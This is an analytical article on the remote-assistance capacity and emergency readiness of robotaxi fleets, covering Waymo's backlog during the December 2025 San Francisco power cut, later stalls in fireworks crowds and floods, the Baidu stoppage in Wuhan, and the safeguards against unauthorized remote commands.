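Suppose 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment to 70 agents, about the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026. If each request takes 30 seconds, each agent has about 429 seconds of work, so they clear the queue in about 7 minutes. If each request takes five minutes, they need about 71 minutes. The table adds a middle case and shows what happens if only half the agents can take requests.

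| Time per request | 70 agents | 35 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 29 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 71 minutes | 143 minutes |

This illustration optimistically assumes that every agent is free and certified to answer, that all requests take equally long, and that no new ones arrive. In practice, Waymo's 70 agents include the event response team and cover every city at once. The illustration also pessimistically assumes that no car solves its own problem while it waits, though Waymo's cars usually do.

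The queue grows when cars send requests faster than agents can answer them. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute if each takes 30 seconds, but only 14 if each takes five minutes. Waiting cars can also lead to more requests, because a taxi stopped at a junction blocks the taxi behind it, which may then ask for help getting round.

Doubling the staff would halve the time needed to clear the queue, but the company would be paying 70 more people to sit idle on most days. It is usually cheaper to reduce the number of requests the cars send, or to take cars off the road before a backlog forms.

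### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked an agent to confirm it could go and waited at the junction for the answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

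According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At around 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and agents fell behind. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.

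The 7,000 crossings alone don't explain the backlog. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in a short burst, or they took much longer than 30 seconds each, or far fewer than 70 agents were available. Waymo described a "concentrated spike", which suggests a burst, but it did not publish the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them.

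Mobile phone networks also failed during the outage, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble connecting to an agent. Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

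Waymo pointed out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. That is fair, but the total is hard to interpret without knowing how long the stops lasted. Fifty half-hour stops on main roads could delay buses and fire engines across the city, a more serious problem than a thousand two-minute stops on quiet streets.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the incident an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this, since Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and its own depots were short of power for the last two.

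### Fifty-three minutes on the phone

The backlog also affected the phone line Waymo runs for emergency crews. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

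Dispatchers had little time to spare, because they were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The fire department's records describe three cases in which a Waymo got in the way:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
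- A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a building fire. A dispatcher called at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The blockage at the substation happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the surge can't explain it. In the Grant Avenue case, the city had already sent companies two messages to avoid the area, the first 11 minutes before the dispatcher called.

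The city counted 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new bookings but doesn't clear cars that are already stuck.

The hotline had also failed six months before the power cut, which gave Waymo a warning. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

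Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, so a 53-minute wait would now break the rule. Representative Kevin Mullin's federal bill would also hold companies accountable for their hotlines, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). But a quick answer helps only if the person who answers can get the car moved. In the ambulance case, the city had apparently got through by phone and was waiting for a roadside crew. Staff could avoid that wait by authorising a manual takeover whenever someone at the scene is able to drive.

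### What Waymo changed

At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Waymo has trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

The most important change is that Waymo can now mark a whole district as having no power. Because the outage explains the dark signals, cars there can cross intersections without contacting remote staff. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said that in a region-wide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

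Letting cars enter junctions without asking an agent should work better than hiring more agents, because it reduces the number of requests to answer. It also removes a safety check. How much that matters depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into the junction, and Waymo has not published that figure. If agents almost always let the car proceed, the checks mainly caused delay.

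At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it has for each remote worker, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. The district-wide instruction also addresses only traffic-light failures, and other events can stop many cars while the lights are working.

### Fireworks, flat batteries and floods

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock after the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some drove away when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling, and crews had to tow them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that the jam trapped city shuttle buses.

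Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of people travelling and unplanned road closures. Underscore SF's *SF's Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Prove Their Biggest Ops Are Fireworks* (2026) reports that ride services had designated pickup and dropoff places along the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, but these did not prevent the chaos. A company that knows about a big fireworks show can plan for crowds even if it can't predict each closure.

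There is no public evidence that a shortage of agents caused this jam, and more agents might have made little difference. Agents can suggest a way around an obstacle, but not when cars fill every lane, and they can't recharge a car remotely. Waymo could have sent fewer cars to the area, moved pickups further out, and called cars back while they still had enough charge to sit in traffic for two hours.

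Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that when driverless cars travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". An agent can't get the fifth car moving until someone has helped the first.

That month, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they can handle large crowds before deploying cars at major events. He has little power to impose such a test himself, because state agencies regulate driverless cars.

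When a storm hit the Bay Area on November 18, 2026, Waymo acted earlier than it had during the power cut. It followed the forecast for hours and reduced its service before pausing it across the region shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. With rain in the forecast, the company could have first brought in the cars nearest to streets that often flood.

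### A hundred cars stopped in Wuhan

The worst known stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more.

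The Baidu robotaxis stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt. Wang (2026) noted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind.

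A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while trucks sped past on both sides. He could not safely get out, so he depended on the help number on the car's screen, but his calls kept cutting off. He eventually reached customer service on a different number, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. That could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them, and each would need a different fix. Baidu employs operators who can drive its cars remotely, but they might not have helped much, because each operator can drive only one car at a time and can't drive any car if the failure has cut the connection.

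Chinese authorities ordered a review, suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Limiting fleet size makes sense while the cause is unknown, because the same fault would do far more damage in 1,000 cars than in 100.

### What a car does when the connection fails

Several American companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles can respond safely without a connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without help, and Nuro's cars are programmed to reach a safe state. If nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, Aurora expects the truck to do something safe by itself, such as leaving the freeway. Tesla did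 not tell Markey what its cars do if the connection drops.

A lost connection is easier for a car to handle on an open road than when it is already waiting for an operator's answer. Suppose a taxi has stopped at a traffic light that has lost power and requested an operator's confirmation that it can cross, and then the phone network fails. The taxi can either stay where it is and block the lane, or drive through the junction without an answer to reach the kerb on the far side. None of the companies told Markey how their cars choose between these options.

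Stopping is usually sensible for a single taxi, because other drivers can go round it, but several stopped taxis can block a street. On a one-way street with two lanes, a second taxi stopped beside the first leaves no lane open. The cars behind cannot leave, and a tow truck may be unable to get in.

Pulling over avoids this only if there is enough room. If 800 taxis had to park at once, at 20 feet of kerb each, they would need about three miles of empty spaces. San Francisco rarely has that much space where it is needed, especially on a Saturday evening. After the power cut, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves, which at least kept them from all driving through the same jammed streets at once.

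Pictures of the power cut show some robotaxis blocking others, according to a Stanford CIS commentary. It says someone may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem. Agents can normally take requests in order of arrival, but in a jam they need a map of all the stopped cars and should help the car at the front first, even if its request arrived last.

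San Francisco's emergency crews have often cleared stalled taxis by driving them away, but they would have to tow a Zoox because it has no steering wheel. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city warned that this could matter most in a fleet-wide failure or an earthquake. The number of tow trucks is limited, and other drivers would need them too.

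### Commands from the wrong person

Even when the connection works, someone might use it to send an unauthorized command. That person could be an outsider, an employee misusing their access, or a caller pretending to be a police officer.

Companies start by checking who is logging in. Waymo and Tesla require a physical device as well as other credentials, so a stolen password should not be enough to log in. Waymo's agents must also use company-managed computers, and its cars and support systems verify each other before exchanging data. Zoox uses a private wireless network that only its approved devices can join.

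The next safeguard limits what each worker can do after logging in. A Waymo agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent is certified to use, and agents cannot change those permissions. Someone certified only to answer questions about cones should be unable to use the tool that prompts a car to move at 2 mph. Tesla assigns operators to cars through software, which also makes it harder for an operator to seek out a particular passenger. Zoox does not show riders' personal information to its tacticians.

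Logs help investigators find out who sent a command. Waymo records every exchange between an agent and a car, and May Mobility also records its agents' screens. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions every week. But logs can't stop a harmful command, and they deter misuse only if workers believe somebody will read them.

The companies also rely on the car to reject dangerous advice. This protects against a command to drive into a wall, but much less well against a false trip instruction, because a car can take a passenger to the wrong address without breaking any traffic law or its sensors detecting a problem. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a second employee to approve any diversion of an occupied car, except in an emergency. None of the letters to Markey describes such a rule.

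The letters also don't explain how staff verify that a caller is a police officer. If the person is at the roadside, the car's cameras can show staff a uniform, a badge or a patrol car, but a phone call from someone elsewhere is harder to verify. The safest general method is to hang up and call the police department back on a number staff already have. In San Mateo, Waymo had called the police itself, so it had less reason to doubt who it was dealing with.

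The amount of checking should depend on the request. If staff wrongly agree to keep an empty taxi parked, the company loses a few minutes. If they wrongly reveal a passenger's location or redirect the passenger's car, they could help a stalker reach that person. Staff should insist on confirmation before doing either of these, even if the caller is impatient.

Verifying a caller's identity is harder when the lines are busy. On December 20, a callback would have further delayed dispatchers who were already on hold. Companies could give emergency dispatch centres a dedicated, authenticated line in advance, so that staff would not need to verify callers during a disaster.

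### What the audit tested

Almost everything known about these safeguards comes from the companies that built them. The main exception is TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. The audit also covered training and cybersecurity. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo this kind of audit.

The public knows the results mainly through Waymo's letter to Markey, which does not mention any attempt by the auditors to break into the system, cut the connection to a group of cars or send the agents hundreds of requests at once. Tesla also has a certificate, for meeting an international standard on managing cybersecurity risks in vehicles. The certificate is some evidence of a careful process, but Tesla's letter gives no results from an attempted attack either.

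The audit took place in the same year as the power cut. Its favourable result is consistent with what happened on December 20, because agents can follow every procedure correctly and still be too few to answer in time. An audit of how they handle individual requests could easily fail to detect such a shortage.

Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and phone networks and block roads all at once, so a company that had prepared for only one of these problems would not be ready. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where a city asks, on the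 road.

Waymo could start with a test that needs no cars. It already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could replay the December 20 requests to the staff on duty today, with the new blackout instructions switched on, and publish how long the last car would have waited.
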